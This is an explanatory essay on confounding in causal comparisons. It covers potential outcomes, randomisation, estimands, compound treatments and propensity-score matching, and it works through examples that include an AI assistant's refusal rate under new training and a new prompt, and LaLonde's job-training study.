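# Confounded comparisons: when the baseline differs from the treatment in more than the factor under study

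## Why a comparison needs everything else equal

Researchers usually study the effect of a drug, a fertiliser or a software change by comparing cases that have it with cases that lack it. The comparison gives the right answer only if the two groups are alike in everything else that affects the result. If they also differ in another such factor, the difference in their results combines the effects of both, and statisticians call the comparison confounded.

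A company wants its AI assistant to refuse harmful requests more often. In a single release, it gives the model new safety training and rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On a fixed set of harmful test requests, the refusal rate rises from 60% to 90%. Someone at the company reports that safety training raised refusals by 30 percentage points.

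That report compares two sides, or arms. The new assistant is the treated arm, and the old assistant is the baseline, which stands in for what would have happened without the training. The training is the target factor, the one property whose effect the comparison is meant to show. The prompt is a side factor, because it also differs between the arms and may also affect refusals. To support its claim, the company needs the counterfactual, which is the refusal rate the new assistant would have had without the training but with everything else unchanged, including the new prompt. The old assistant's 60% may be a poor substitute because it was measured under the old prompt.

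### Potential outcomes and the four cells

Y*ᵢ*(1) is the outcome for test request *i* if the model has had the training, and Y*ᵢ*(0) is the outcome if it has not, with all else the same. An outcome is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. These are the potential outcomes, and the effect of the training on request *i* is Y*ᵢ*(1) − Y*ᵢ*(0). Only one of the two occurs in any one run. The textbook chapter *Causal inference using regression on the treatment variable* calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It illustrates the problem with a table that shows both outcomes for each of 100 people, then repeats the table as a researcher would see it, with a question mark in place of one outcome in every row.

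Researchers therefore settle for averages over many cases, in which opposite effects can offset each other. If, out of every 100 requests, the training makes the assistant refuse 12 it used to answer and answer 7 it used to refuse, the refusal rate rises by only 5 points, although 19 outcomes have changed. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, give an extreme example in which half of all cases respond only with the treatment and half only without it. Both arms then show a response rate of 50%, so the average effect is zero even though the treatment has changed every outcome.

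The missing outcome is less of an obstacle with software than in medicine, because the company can reload the old model and run it under the new prompt. This is a close substitute for the counterfactual. It is like cutting a piece of plastic in two and exposing one half to a chemical, which assumes that both halves would have reacted alike. Suppose the company accepts that assumption and runs the two combinations it never released.

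| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Without new training | 60% | 80% |
| With new training | 65% | 90% |

Write R(t, p) for the refusal rate, where t is 1 with the training and 0 without, and p is 1 under the new prompt and 0 under the old. The gap that the company reported then splits as follows:

R(1,1) − R(0,0) = [R(1,0) − R(0,0)] + [R(0,1) − R(0,0)] + [R(1,1) − R(1,0) − R(0,1) + R(0,0)]

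90 − 60 = (65 − 60) + (80 − 60) + (90 − 65 − 80 + 60)

30 = 5 + 20 + 5

Training alone adds 5 points and the prompt alone adds 20. If the two effects just added up, the assistant with both would refuse 85%. It refuses 90%, and the extra 5 points are the interaction, a gain that appears only when both changes are present.

So the training has no single effect. It adds 65 − 60 = 5 points under the old prompt and 90 − 80 = 10 under the new one. Either way, the report's figure of 30 points is wrong. Nobody could have discovered this from the two figures the company started with, because a gap between 60% and 90% is compatible with the training causing all of the gain, causing none of it, or lowering the score while the prompt more than made up the loss. Testing another ten thousand requests would give more precise estimates of the 60% and the 90%, but it wouldn't show how much of the gap came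 from the training.

### How a second difference gets in

A side factor distorts a comparison only under certain conditions, and a little algebra makes them exact. Suppose the outcome y depends on the treatment T and one side factor x in a straight-line way:

y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂x + error

Here β₁ is the effect of the treatment and β₂ the effect of the side factor. Comparing the arms without accounting for x gives β₁ + β₂γ₁ on average, where γ₁ is the difference in x between the treated arm and the baseline. The bias, β₂γ₁, is zero if the side factor has no effect on the outcome or if the arms have equal amounts of it. Differences between two arms therefore don't prove confounding. With several side factors, the biases can cancel, as Greenland and colleagues point out, so a comparison between two very different groups may still be fair, though it would be rash to count on that.

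γ₁ can be nonzero when cases end up in one arm or the other for reasons related to the outcome. *Causal inference using regression on the treatment variable* gives the example of a useless treatment that doctors happen to give to healthier patients. The treated patients do better afterwards, but they would have done so without the treatment. In the reverse case, a treatment helps everyone but goes to the sickest patients, and the two groups may have equal outcomes, which hides the real benefit.

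The epidemiologist Major Greenwood gave a numerical example of the same problem in 1935, which Morabia (2011) reproduces in *History of the modern epidemiological concept of confounding*. In his imaginary trial of an inoculation, 50% of high-risk patients and 5% of low-risk patients die, whether or not they are inoculated. The inoculated group has 100 high-risk and 1,000 low-risk patients, while the uninoculated group has 1,000 high-risk and 100 low-risk patients. Pooling the risk levels gives 100 deaths among the 1,100 inoculated patients (9%) and 505 among the 1,100 uninoculated (46%). The inoculation therefore appears to prevent four in five deaths, although it has no effect at either risk level.

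The company could make this mistake too if it took its figures from live traffic instead of a fixed test set. In the month after the release, users might have sent cruder requests that any version of the assistant would have refused.

The treatment itself can also contain a second change. This happened in the original example, where both arms received the same requests but the release contained a new prompt as well as new training. Later sections call a treatment made of several components a compound treatment. The placebo effect is a standard example from medicine. A patient who takes a new pill receives a chemical and also believes that a doctor is treating him, so a comparison with patients who take nothing measures the combined effect of both.

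### What randomisation does and does not do

Random assignment deals with the uneven sorting of cases. If the company tosses a coin to decide whether each incoming request goes to the old or the new release, the choice doesn't depend on how crude the request is, who sent it or in which month. Apart from luck, the two releases then receive similar mixes of requests, even in properties that nobody has thought of measuring. The average outcome of the requests sent to the old release can therefore be used to estimate how the other requests would have fared on that release.

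The experiment might well show 60% and 90% again. The company would then have a sound estimate of the effect of the *release* on its real traffic, but it would know no more than before about the effect of the training. Assigning requests by coin flip doesn't separate the training from the prompt, because every request handled with the new training also gets the new prompt.

Greenland and colleagues describe a drug trial with the same flaw. Two drugs cure everyone who takes them, but one causes a harmless, unpleasant flushing, and only 70% of the patients assigned to it keep taking it, against 100% for the other. If nobody recovers untreated, a perfectly randomised trial will show cure rates of 70% and 100% for two equally potent drugs. These figures help a doctor decide which drug to prescribe, but they are a very inaccurate measure of what the drugs do in the body, because the flushing led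 some patients to stop treatment. Such problems have to be fixed in the design of the treatments. Trials control placebo effects by blinding, which keeps patients from knowing which arm they are in, as Fuller (2019) notes in *The Confounding Question of Confounding Causes in Randomized Trials*.

Even in sorting cases into arms, randomisation achieves less than people often claim. The philosopher John Worrall objected that a trial may have indefinitely many potential confounding causes, and that chance will probably leave the arms unequal in at least one. Fuller calculates that if each independent cause has a 95% probability of being balanced, the probability that fourteen of them all are is 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49. Fourteen is surely too few, since dozens of genes influence most diseases. Chance imbalances sometimes have real consequences. Vandenbroucke (2002), in *The history of confounding*,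 cites a large American diabetes trial in which one arm had the better prognosis from the start.

The statistician Stephen Senn replied to Worrall that the groups do not need to be balanced, and that the usual analysis of trials already assumes they will not be. This seems right, because a difference in one gene matters only through its contribution to the total difference in outcomes that the arms would have shown without any treatment. Randomisation makes that total zero on average and small in large trials, and the confidence interval around the result allows for its likely size. Fuller argues differently but reaches a compatible conclusion: balance in every cause is the wrong ideal, and the purpose of randomisation is to prevent systematic imbalance when the trial begins. If patients later drop out of one arm more than the other for reasons connected with their health, systematic imbalance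 returns.

### From Mill to the counterfactual definition

The requirement that all else be equal is much older than random assignment. In his 1843 treatise on logic, John Stuart Mill described the method of difference. If a phenomenon occurs in one instance but not in another, and the two have "every circumstance in common save one", then that one circumstance is the cause or the effect of the phenomenon, or a necessary part of its cause. Fuller mentions in a footnote that Mill did not think the method applied to comparisons between groups, and groups of people never share every circumstance.

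Mill also used the word "confounded", requiring that the known circumstances of an experiment have no effects "susceptible of being confounded with those of the agents" under study. Historians of the idea disagree about what he meant. Greenland and colleagues take him to mean mistaking the effect of some extraneous circumstance for the effect of the agent. In the refusal example, that would be attributing the prompt's 20 points to the training. Morabia thinks he meant causes that modify one another's effects. In the example, that modification would be the 5 points of interaction.

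In the 1920s the word "confounding" acquired a technical and surprisingly favourable sense in agriculture. Sir John Russell, director of the English experimental station Rothamsted, advised that an experiment should address only one question at a time. Ronald Fisher, the station's statistician, argued for varying several factors together in *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926). Differences in soil made this difficult. An experiment on three fertilisers, each present or absent, has eight combinations, but a patch of even ground may have room for only four plots. Fisher divided the combinations between patches so that any difference in the soil would be mixed up with a complicated interaction that he expected to be negligible. He deliberately gave up information about that interaction to keep the main comparisons clean. Fisher (1937) devoted a chapter of *The Design of Experiments*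 to the technique, titled "Confounding".

The exact date he began to use the word is uncertain. Morabia dates the verb to the 1926 paper, but Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, finds the idea only foreshadowed there, and *Field experiments of factorial design* dates the technique to 1927. Yates used the word in the title of a 1933 paper, *The principles of orthogonality and confounding in replicated experiments*.

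The word took on its present, unwelcome meaning in the social sciences. Vandenbroucke credits the sociologist Leslie Kish, who in 1959 wrote of uncontrolled extraneous variables that are confounded with the ones a study is about, and epidemiologists were using the term by the 1970s. Potential outcomes had meanwhile developed separately, from a paper by Jerzy Neyman in 1923 through the work of Donald Rubin in the 1970s. Greenland and colleagues brought the strands together and gave a definition that needs no list of side factors at all. Let μ_A1 be the average outcome in the treated arm A, μ_A0 the average that the same arm would have had without the treatment, and μ_B0 the average in the baseline B. Confounding is present when μ_A0 and μ_B0 differ. The observed gap is then the sum of a true effect and a bias:

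μ_A1 − μ_B0 = (μ_A1 − μ_A0) + (μ_A0 − μ_B0)

They distinguished this from something else that statisticians call confounding, a change in the estimate when the analyst splits the data by another variable. Such a change doesn't by itself show that a comparison is flawed. Suppose a treatment raises the success rate from 60% to 80% in one half of a population and from 20% to 40% in the other. The odds of success rise by a factor of 2.67 in each half but by only 2.25 in the whole population, where the rate goes from 40% to 60%, even though the arms are comparable and neither figure is biased.

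For the assistant, with the requests under the new prompt as arm A, the equation is 30 = (90 − 80) + (80 − 60). The training contributed 10 points and the bias is 20. The interaction now counts towards the training, because the question is what the training did under the new prompt. If the question is instead what the training would have done for the old assistant under the old prompt, the same 30-point gap is an effect of 5 plus a bias of 25.

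## Deciding which difference the comparison should measure

In the refusal example, the size of the training's effect depended on the research question, so a researcher has to settle on a question before choosing a baseline. In statistics, the estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. Stating it in full means naming the factor that changes, the alternative to it, what stays fixed, what may change as a consequence, and the cases the answer covers.

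"The effect of exercise on the heart" leaves nearly all of this open. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, advise researchers to specify the duration, frequency, intensity and type of exercise, and also how people would otherwise spend the time. The last item is easy to forget, but half an hour of running will probably look better next to half an hour of television than next to half an hour of brisk walking. If the outcome is a heart attack within ten years, a complete estimand might look like this:

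| Part of the estimand | Example |
|---|---|
| Factor | Half an hour of running every day |
| Alternative | Half an hour of television every day |
| What stays fixed | Age, family history, weight and health at the start |
| What may change as a consequence | Weight, blood pressure and health afterwards |
| Cases | Non-smokers aged 40 |

The quantity is then the average of Y*ᵢ*(running) − Y*ᵢ*(television) over all non-smokers aged 40.

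The average effect of a treatment can depend on which cases are included. Hernán and Robins invent a family of 20 Greek gods, of whom ten would die if everyone had a heart transplant and ten would die if no one did, so the average effect is zero. Among the ten women, a transplant raises the number of deaths from four to six, and among the ten men it lowers the number from six to four. Surgeons tend to choose patients who they think will benefit, so the average effect on patients who had an operation can also differ from the average effect on everyone with the disease.

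### Consequences of the factor must be free to change

Comparing runners with television watchers who weigh the same at the end of the study leaves out part of running's total effect on heart attacks, because running reduces weight and people who weigh less have fewer heart attacks. Suppose that daily running reduces weight by 5 kg, that each kilogram lost lowers the risk of a heart attack by 0.2 percentage points, and that running lowers the risk by another percentage point in other ways. Running then lowers the risk by 2 percentage points in total, but the comparison at equal weight would show only 1.

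Total effect: 5 × 0.2 + 1 = 2 points

Effect with weight held fixed: 1 point

Suppose the factor changes an intermediate variable by *a*, each unit of that variable changes the outcome by *b*, and the factor also has a direct effect *c*. The total effect is *ab* + *c*, but holding the intermediate variable fixed leaves only *c*. *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019) discusses a chain with no direct effect, such as a diet that prolongs life only by lowering cholesterol. The total effect is then *ab*, and a researcher who compared people with equal cholesterol would wrongly conclude that the diet does nothing.

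In existing data, matching on a consequence can also introduce a new side factor. Among people who are equally slim at the end of the study, the runners may be slim because they run, while some of the television watchers are slim because they are ill, which would make running look better than it is.

The researcher can sort the properties by asking whether each would have been different if only the target factor had changed. The two groups should match on weight before the first run, because running could not have affected it, but they should be free to differ in weight ten years later, because running would have changed that. Someone who wants to know whether running does anything beyond reducing weight does need to hold later weight fixed, but that measures only a direct effect, and calling it "the effect of running" would mislead people.

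### One name for several treatments

Even a clearly named factor may cover several treatments. Hernán and VanderWeele (2011), in *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference*, give the example of "prevention of obesity", which people can achieve in many ways. A study that doesn't distinguish them estimates an average over those that occurred.

Suppose that avoiding obesity by exercise lowers the ten-year risk of death by 4 percentage points and avoiding it by dieting lowers the risk by 1 point. In a town where 80% of the people who avoid obesity do it by exercise and 20% by dieting, the average effect of prevention is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 points. In a town with the proportions reversed, it is 1.6 points. Both estimates can be free of bias. But if a third town funds diet classes because of the 3.4-point estimate, the effect there should be about 1 point. Hernán and VanderWeele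 warn that such effects can be unpredictable when nobody knows which versions of the treatment people received.

The consistency assumption requires that the observed outcome for a person who received treatment *a* equal Y*ᵢ*(*a*), the potential outcome under that treatment. But Y*ᵢ*(*a*) may not have a single value. Hernán and Robins imagine that Zeus gains 20 kg between the ages of 35 and 40. He has a fatal heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but no fatal attack before 50 if he gains it by eating more. We therefore can't say what gaining 20 kg does to him without specifying how he gains it.

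VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, deal with this by writing Y*ᵢ*(*a*, *k*) for the outcome of person *i* under treatment *a* delivered in version *k*. Treatment variation irrelevance is the condition that

Y*ᵢ*(*a*, *k*) = Y*ᵢ*(*a*, *k*′) for every person and every two versions *k* and *k*′.

If the assumption holds, people may receive different versions of the treatment without harming the comparison. If it fails, a more limited form of consistency can still hold, in which the observed outcome equals Y*ᵢ*(*a*, *k*) for the version that the person actually received.

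Whether the condition holds depends on the outcome. How an applicant became obese probably affects his heart, but an employer who sees only a photograph and a résumé can't react to it. Experts have to judge each case. They agree that it makes no difference whether people run round a park clockwise or anticlockwise, though Hernán and Robins point out that later research could prove the experts wrong. In Hernán and Robins's transplant example, the researcher wants to study surgeons with at least ten recent transplants but has data only on surgeons with fewer. Someone could argue that a surgeon learns nearly as much from five transplants as from ten, but it would be hard to argue the same for one transplant.

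The version of a treatment that people receive can also depend on whether they chose it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed, which some mothers continue for months and others soon stop. Mothers who start because of a health programme may continue for a different length of time from mothers who start of their own accord, so their babies' weight at three months may differ too.

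Random assignment doesn't remove the problem. Hernán and Robins describe two randomised trials of an operation with identical populations and written protocols. In one, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the other, patients go to surgeons without regard to risk or experience, and many high-risk patients die. The protocol didn't specify how to match patients with surgeons, so the two trials tested different treatments.

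### What to do when versions differ

The most direct remedy is to treat each version as a separate treatment, so that "surgery" becomes surgery by surgeon 1, by surgeon 2 and so on. This requires a record of which version each patient received and enough patients for each version.

Without such a record, researchers can still estimate the average over versions as they occurred. VanderWeele and Hernán write this overall effect as

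E[Y(1, K(1))] − E[Y(0, K(0))],

where K(1) is the version a person would receive if treated and K(0) the version of the alternative that the same person would otherwise receive. They prove that the usual methods can estimate it without any data on versions, but the researcher may have to adjust for more side factors than usual. For example, a health plan might affect both whether a patient has surgery and which surgeon operates. Even if it affects survival in no other way, a study that ignores it can give a biased answer, because it is a common cause of treatment and version. A randomised trial has no such common causes.

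The researcher can also choose the mix of versions. VanderWeele and Hernán discuss a study by Taubman and colleagues of how much coronary heart disease there would be if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. People who already did so kept their actual amount. The study considered two rules for everyone else. One raised them to exactly 30 minutes, and the other gave each person an amount drawn at random from those of similar people who already met the minimum. Both rules satisfy "at least 30 minutes", but many people would exercise for longer under the second, so the two can give different predictions.

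Averaging over versions of a treatment also weakens any claim that one treatment is better than another. If surgery leads to 70% survival and radiotherapy to 65%, surgery is better under current practice. But if the 5% of radiotherapy patients treated on the newest machines have 80% survival, and other patients would do as well on them, a hospital that bought those machines might do better with radiotherapy. VanderWeele and Hernán point out that this can happen whenever the best version of the alternative is rare.

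### When the whole bundle is the right object

Many decisions don't require separating the components. Suppose a clinic is choosing between two hearing aids, and one has a better microphone and comes with a better fitting service. The clinic will get the microphone and the service together, so it should compare the two products as sold. The comparison still has to be fair in other ways, for example by giving both products to similar patients. But an engineer who wants to know whether the microphone is worth copying needs to compare the two hearing aids with the same fitting service.

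VanderWeele and Hernán make the same point about surgery. A patient who can't choose the surgeon should want to know the average effect across surgeons. A health service deciding between surgery and radiotherapy for cancer should too, because the most skilled surgeon can't operate on everybody. Restricting the study to that surgeon would give a clearer answer, but not about the average effect the health service needs to know.

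Schwartz and Lellouch (1967), in *Explanatory and Pragmatic Attitudes in Therapeutical Trials*, named these two kinds of question, and medicine still uses their terms. A pragmatic trial helps someone choose between treatments, and an explanatory trial shows what a component does. In their example, a drug may make radiotherapy more effective, but patients must take it for some time beforehand. A doctor choosing between the two courses of treatment needs a baseline of immediate radiotherapy, because without the drug there is no reason to wait. A researcher studying what the drug does biologically should make the baseline patients wait equally long. Otherwise the comparison mixes the drug's benefit with the harm of the delay.

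The trial in the previous section, in which one of two equally potent drugs caused flushing, answered the pragmatic question but not the explanatory one. Hernán and Robins add that investigators in a pragmatic trial may deliberately leave parts of the treatment unspecified, so that patients receive the versions they would get in ordinary practice.

The result of comparing two bundles may not apply once a component changes. If the hearing-aid company cuts its fitting service, the clinic can't tell how much of the old advantage is left, but the engineer's result about the microphone may still be useful. A rewritten prompt is also a bundle, since one edit can change wording, length and tone together.

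### Factors that nobody can change alone

People can change some factors only by changing something else, and researchers disagree about whether such factors have effects that a study can estimate. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argued that observational studies of obesity and mortality violate consistency because they don't specify how people's body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) would change, and different methods may lead to different death rates at the same BMI. On this view, researchers should instead study the effect of a specified diet or exercise programme.

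Hernán and Robins give practical reasons for the same advice. Comparing obese and non-obese people at age 40 amounts to imitating an experiment that makes obese people slim overnight, which almost never happens. Leaving the method of weight loss unspecified also makes it harder to know which other factors to measure, because the factors that set dieters apart from other people may not be the ones that set exercisers apart. If the data don't record the method, Hernán and Robins suggest at least asking a realistic question, such as what would happen if people lost 5% of their BMI every year while it stayed above 25. They admit that this question is still not fully defined.

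The computer scientist Judea Pearl disagrees in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018). He defines the effect of obesity through an imaginary intervention that sets obesity to a given level and changes nothing else except through obesity. Diet and exercise aren't part of the definition, so their side effects can't make it ambiguous. He compares obesity with the pressure in a tyre. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, yet it makes sense to say that pressure affects how bumpy the ride is. He argues that if Hernán and Taubman were right, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ either.

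Pearl also thinks such effects have practical uses. For example, knowing how much obesity affects health can help people decide whether to look for better ways to reduce it. He acknowledges that nobody can test the effect directly, but data may be able to contradict other consequences of a causal model that implies it.

Pearl draws too strong a conclusion from some of his examples. He says that someone who knows obesity to be harmless should turn away a salesman with a drug that reduces it. But the drug might also lower blood pressure, which would make it worth having. Pearl's 2019 paper avoids this problem by limiting the conclusion to the part of a treatment's effect that works through obesity.

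Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, object that high blood pressure and inherited cancer genes would no longer count as causes, and that epidemiologists would be left studying only interventions. For genes the objection seems too strong, since Hernán and Robins don't require an intervention to be feasible. They note that scientists considered the effects of genetic variants sufficiently well defined before anyone could modify genes. They do require people to know what change they are talking about, which is often not the case for obesity.

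Pearl seems right that a causal model can define an effect of obesity that doesn't depend on how the weight is lost, and Hernán seems right that a comparison of death rates by BMI may not estimate it. Comparing several methods of weight loss can provide some evidence of how much the method matters. If dieting, exercise and a drug all reduce deaths by about the same amount per kilogram lost, weight itself is probably responsible. If the amounts differ widely, at least some of the methods must also affect health in other ways, and an average across them will be a poor estimate of any one method's effect.

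### Four positions on one hospital comparison

Race is a harder case than obesity, because people disagree about what race is as well as how it could change. VanderWeele and Hernán discuss black and white patients with acute respiratory distress who all receive the same kind of mechanical ventilation, but whose monitoring may differ in quality. Suppose the two groups are alike in age and severity of illness, and 70% of the white patients survive but only 60% of the black patients. Suppose also that 80% of the white patients and 40% of the black patients receive good monitoring, which raises survival among black patients from 52% to 72%. What is the effect of race on survival?

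Hernán would replace this with a question about something the hospital could do. If black patients received good monitoring as often as white patients, their survival would be 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 52 = 68%, compared with 0.4 × 72 + 0.6 × 52 = 60% now. Better monitoring would therefore remove 8 points of the 10-point gap, provided that no unmeasured factor affects both monitoring and survival. This doesn't explain why black patients receive good monitoring less often, and it leaves out any effect of race on how ill people are when they arrive, because the comparison holds severity fixed.

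Pearl would allow the original question. For the total effect of race, he would let everything that race affects change with it, which could include where people live, their insurance and how ill they become. Some people would never have needed a ventilator if their race had been different, so the total effect could be much larger or smaller than 10 points. The definition is clear once someone has drawn up a causal model, but records of ventilated patients lack most of the information the model requires.

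Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, treat race as a set of elements, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which researchers can vary or observe separately. In the hospital, they might study how staff respond to a patient's dialect, or compare black patients from different neighbourhoods. Researchers can then study questions about race without having to change anyone's race. But the separate effects may not add up to a total effect, because the elements can interact, as the training and the prompt did. A patient's dialect might matter only in a hospital that is short of staff.

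Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, doubt that a social category can be separated from its effects in this way. Writing mainly about sex, they argue that many of its supposed effects are part of what the category *is* in a given society. If race is similar, then living in a segregated neighbourhood or receiving worse care is part of what it means to be black in that society. A researcher who holds all of these things fixed is left with little more than skin colour, and so hasn't isolated race. On this view, the 2 points that remain after equalising monitoring are not the "pure" effect of race, and the other 8 points also have something to do with race.

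This objection seems strong against the phrase "the effect of race, all else equal" but weak against the calculation about monitoring. If the assumptions hold, giving black patients good monitoring as often as white patients would save 8 more lives in every 100. A researcher can report that figure without settling the dispute over what race is, as long as they call it the effect of monitoring.

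## Finding a matched baseline in existing data

Researchers often can't run an experiment, because the treatment happened years ago or because assigning it at random would be unethical. They then have to find a baseline in existing records. Matching means choosing baseline cases that resemble the treated cases on measured properties, so that the average outcome of the baseline cases can be used to estimate what would have happened to the treated cases without the treatment.

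Suppose a town ran a six-month job-training course and wants to estimate the course's average effect on participants' earnings. The town has earnings records for the participants and for several hundred other residents.

### Eligibility and the starting date

The researcher first decides who could have taken the course and applies the same rule to both arms. If the course accepted only residents aged 18 to 40, a man of 60 doesn't belong in the baseline, however similar he is in other ways.

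Follow-up should then begin on the same date in both arms, the date the participants started the course, say 1 January. Everyone who started should count as trained, not only those who finished in June. People who fell ill or lost motivation will have left the course by then, while similar people are still in the baseline, so counting only those who finished would make the course look better than it was. Properties recorded before 1 January are safe to match on, because attending the course cannot have affected them.

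### Which properties to match on

The next step is to list everything that may have affected both enrolment and later earnings, such as schooling, health, ambition and earnings in previous years. The groups can differ in a property that affected only enrolment. For example, people who live near the training centre may enrol more often, but if distance is connected with earnings only through enrolment, matching on it would only discard good baseline cases.

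Write T = 1 for people who took the course, T = 0 for the others, and X for the measured properties. Matching relies on an assumption called unconfoundedness, which Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, state for this estimand as

T ⫫ Y(0) | X

The assumption is that, among people with the same X, knowing who took the course gives no information about what they would have earned without it. This is probably false if ambitious people enrol more often and the records contain no measure of ambition. The data can't show whether the assumption is true, because nobody observes Y(0) for the participants.

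The list should leave out consequences of the course. As the previous section showed, matching on them can hide part of an effect or introduce a new side factor, and the bias can even reverse the effect's sign. Suppose half the residents are motivated and will have a job by July with or without the course, while the other half will have one only if they take it. Motivated people earn $12,000 a year, and the others earn $8,000 with a job and $4,000 without. If the course changes nothing else, it raises average earnings by $2,000. But if the researcher compares only people who had a job in July, the trained group includes both types and earns $10,000 on average, while the untrained group is all motivated and earns $12,000, so the course appears to lower earnings by $2,000.

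### Propensity scores and overlap

With two or three properties, the researcher can compare people who are identical on all of them. With ten yes-or-no properties there are already 1,024 possible profiles, and many will contain nobody from one of the arms. In 1983 the statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin found a way to reduce the list to a single number. The propensity score is the probability of treatment given the measured properties:

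e(x) = Pr(T = 1 | X = x)

They proved that if unconfoundedness holds given all of X, it also holds given the score alone. People with the same score may have different profiles, but on average the treated and untreated people at that score have the same mix of profiles.

Here are invented figures for the town.

| Residents | Trained | Untrained | Propensity score | Average earnings, trained | Average earnings, untrained |
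|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No job last year, left school early | 60 | 40 | 0.6 | $6,000 | $5,000 |
| No job last year, finished school | 20 | 80 | 0.2 | $9,000 | $8,000 |
| Job last year, left school early | 20 | 80 | 0.2 | $11,000 | $10,000 |
| Job last year, finished school | 0 | 200 | 0 | – | $20,000 |

The trained residents earned $7,600 on average and the untrained $14,100, so a direct comparison suggests that the course lowered earnings by $6,500. But within every profile that includes both trained and untrained residents, the trained earned $1,000 more. Comparing residents with the same score gives the same $1,000 difference. The trained averaged $6,000 and the untrained $5,000 at a score of 0.6, and they averaged $10,000 and $9,000 at 0.2, where two profiles are pooled.

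Instead of forming groups, we can weight each untrained resident by e/(1 − e), which is 1.5 in the first row, 0.25 in the next two and 0 in the last. The 40 people in the first row then count as 60 and each group of 80 counts as 20, which matches the mix of profiles among the trained. Average earnings in the weighted baseline are $6,600, which is $1,000 less than the $7,600 for the trained residents.

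The comparison leaves out the 200 residents in the last row because nobody like them took the course. Overlap means that comparable cases exist in both arms. For an effect on the treated, every treated person's score must be below 1, so that similar untreated people exist. If some participants have no counterpart, the researcher can drop them, which changes the estimand, or use a regression line to guess what their counterparts would have earned. The guess may be poor if the line extends far beyond the data, which may happen when all the AI models trained in a certain way come from one company.

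In real data the researcher has to estimate the score, with a logistic regression or a machine-learning method, and compare its distribution in the two arms. One of several rules for discarding cases is to drop everyone with a score outside 0.1 to 0.9. Another is to drop only the untreated cases with scores below the lowest score among the treated cases.

### Checking balance

After matching or weighting, the researcher checks that the arms really are alike. The usual measure is the standardised mean difference, the gap between two averages divided by a typical standard deviation:

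d = (m_T − m_B) / √[(s_T² + s_B²) / 2]

Here m_T and m_B are the averages of a property in the treated arm and the baseline, and s_T and s_B are its standard deviations. In the town, 80% of the trained and 30% of the untrained left school early, so d = 0.5 / √[(0.16 + 0.21) / 2] = 1.16. After weighting, the proportion is 80% in both arms and d is zero. Researchers commonly accept values between −0.1 and 0.1. They prefer d to a significance test because a large imbalance can be statistically insignificant in a small sample.

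If balance is poor, the researcher revises the score or the matching and checks again, preferably before looking at any outcomes. The researcher then estimates the effect as the difference in average outcomes between the matched arms. Many researchers add a regression to remove small remaining imbalances. Some of these combined methods are "doubly robust", meaning that with enough data they give the right adjusted difference if either the model of the score or the model of the outcome is correct.

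### LaLonde's test

The town can't check its answer of $1,000 against the truth, but in 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde published a study of a programme where he could. The National Supported Work programme gave up to a year of training and work experience to people with very poor job prospects, and its organisers had assigned applicants at random. In LaLonde's sample of men, the 297 who received training earned $886 more in 1978 than the 425 who did not. He then replaced the randomised baseline with men from two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), to see whether the methods economists used at the time would still produce an estimate of $886.

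They usually didn't. These are some of his estimates for men, which Imbens and Xu reprint:

| Method | Randomised baseline | CPS baseline | PSID baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in 1978 earnings | $886 | −$8,870 | −$15,578 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$4,416 | −$8,067 |
| Difference in earnings growth, 1975–78 | $847 | $1,714 | $425 |
| Adjusted for all variables, including 1975 earnings | $662 | −$805 | −$1,228 |

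The choice of method hardly mattered with the randomised baseline, but with the CPS men an economist could have reported anything from a large loss to almost double the true gain. Tests of how well each model fitted were little help in choosing between them. The men in the surveys were about ten years older than the trained men and had earned $13,650 (CPS) and $19,060 (PSID) in 1975, while the trained men had earned $3,070.

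In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They restricted the sample to men whose 1974 earnings were also known, which left 185 of the 297 trained men and raised the experimental benchmark to $1,794. Then they used propensity scores to select the survey men who resembled the trained men, and their estimates came close to the benchmark.

Finding a match for these 185 men among the CPS men took a lot of selection, because the two groups differed greatly. Calculated from the published averages, the standardised difference between them is −1.75 for 1975 earnings and −0.80 for age. Between the 185 and their randomised baseline, the difference in earnings is only 0.08. However, 71% of the 185 were high-school dropouts, compared with 83% of the randomised baseline, a standardised difference of −0.29. Even with randomisation, chance can produce imbalances that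 an observational researcher would want to correct.

Discarding almost the whole survey reduces precision less than one might expect. The standard error is proportional to √(1/N_T + 1/N_B), where N_T and N_B are the numbers of cases in the treatment and baseline arms. Cutting the baseline from 15,922 men to 185 raises the standard error by about 41% (Imbens and Xu give 30%, but their formula gives 41%).

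Dehejia and Wahba changed the method, the men and the list of measured properties all at once, so the contrast between their study and LaLonde's is itself confounded. It doesn't show that propensity scores work better than LaLonde's methods. Imbens and Xu separated these changes by applying modern methods to LaLonde's original men. The estimates fell within fairly narrow ranges but were mostly negative, as Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd had also found, so the new methods weren't enough by themselves.

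Imbens and Xu also reanalysed the smaller sample with about ten methods. With the CPS baseline, every adjusted estimate was positive. When they trimmed the data to improve overlap, which removed 21 of the trained men, the estimates clustered around $1,911, the experimental benchmark for the remaining men. With the PSID baseline, the adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420 before trimming. After trimming, they were closer together but all negative, while the benchmark was $306. The samples were too small to rule out chance as the explanation for this gap. The two trimmed samples had different benchmarks because trimming changes which people the estimated effect applies to.

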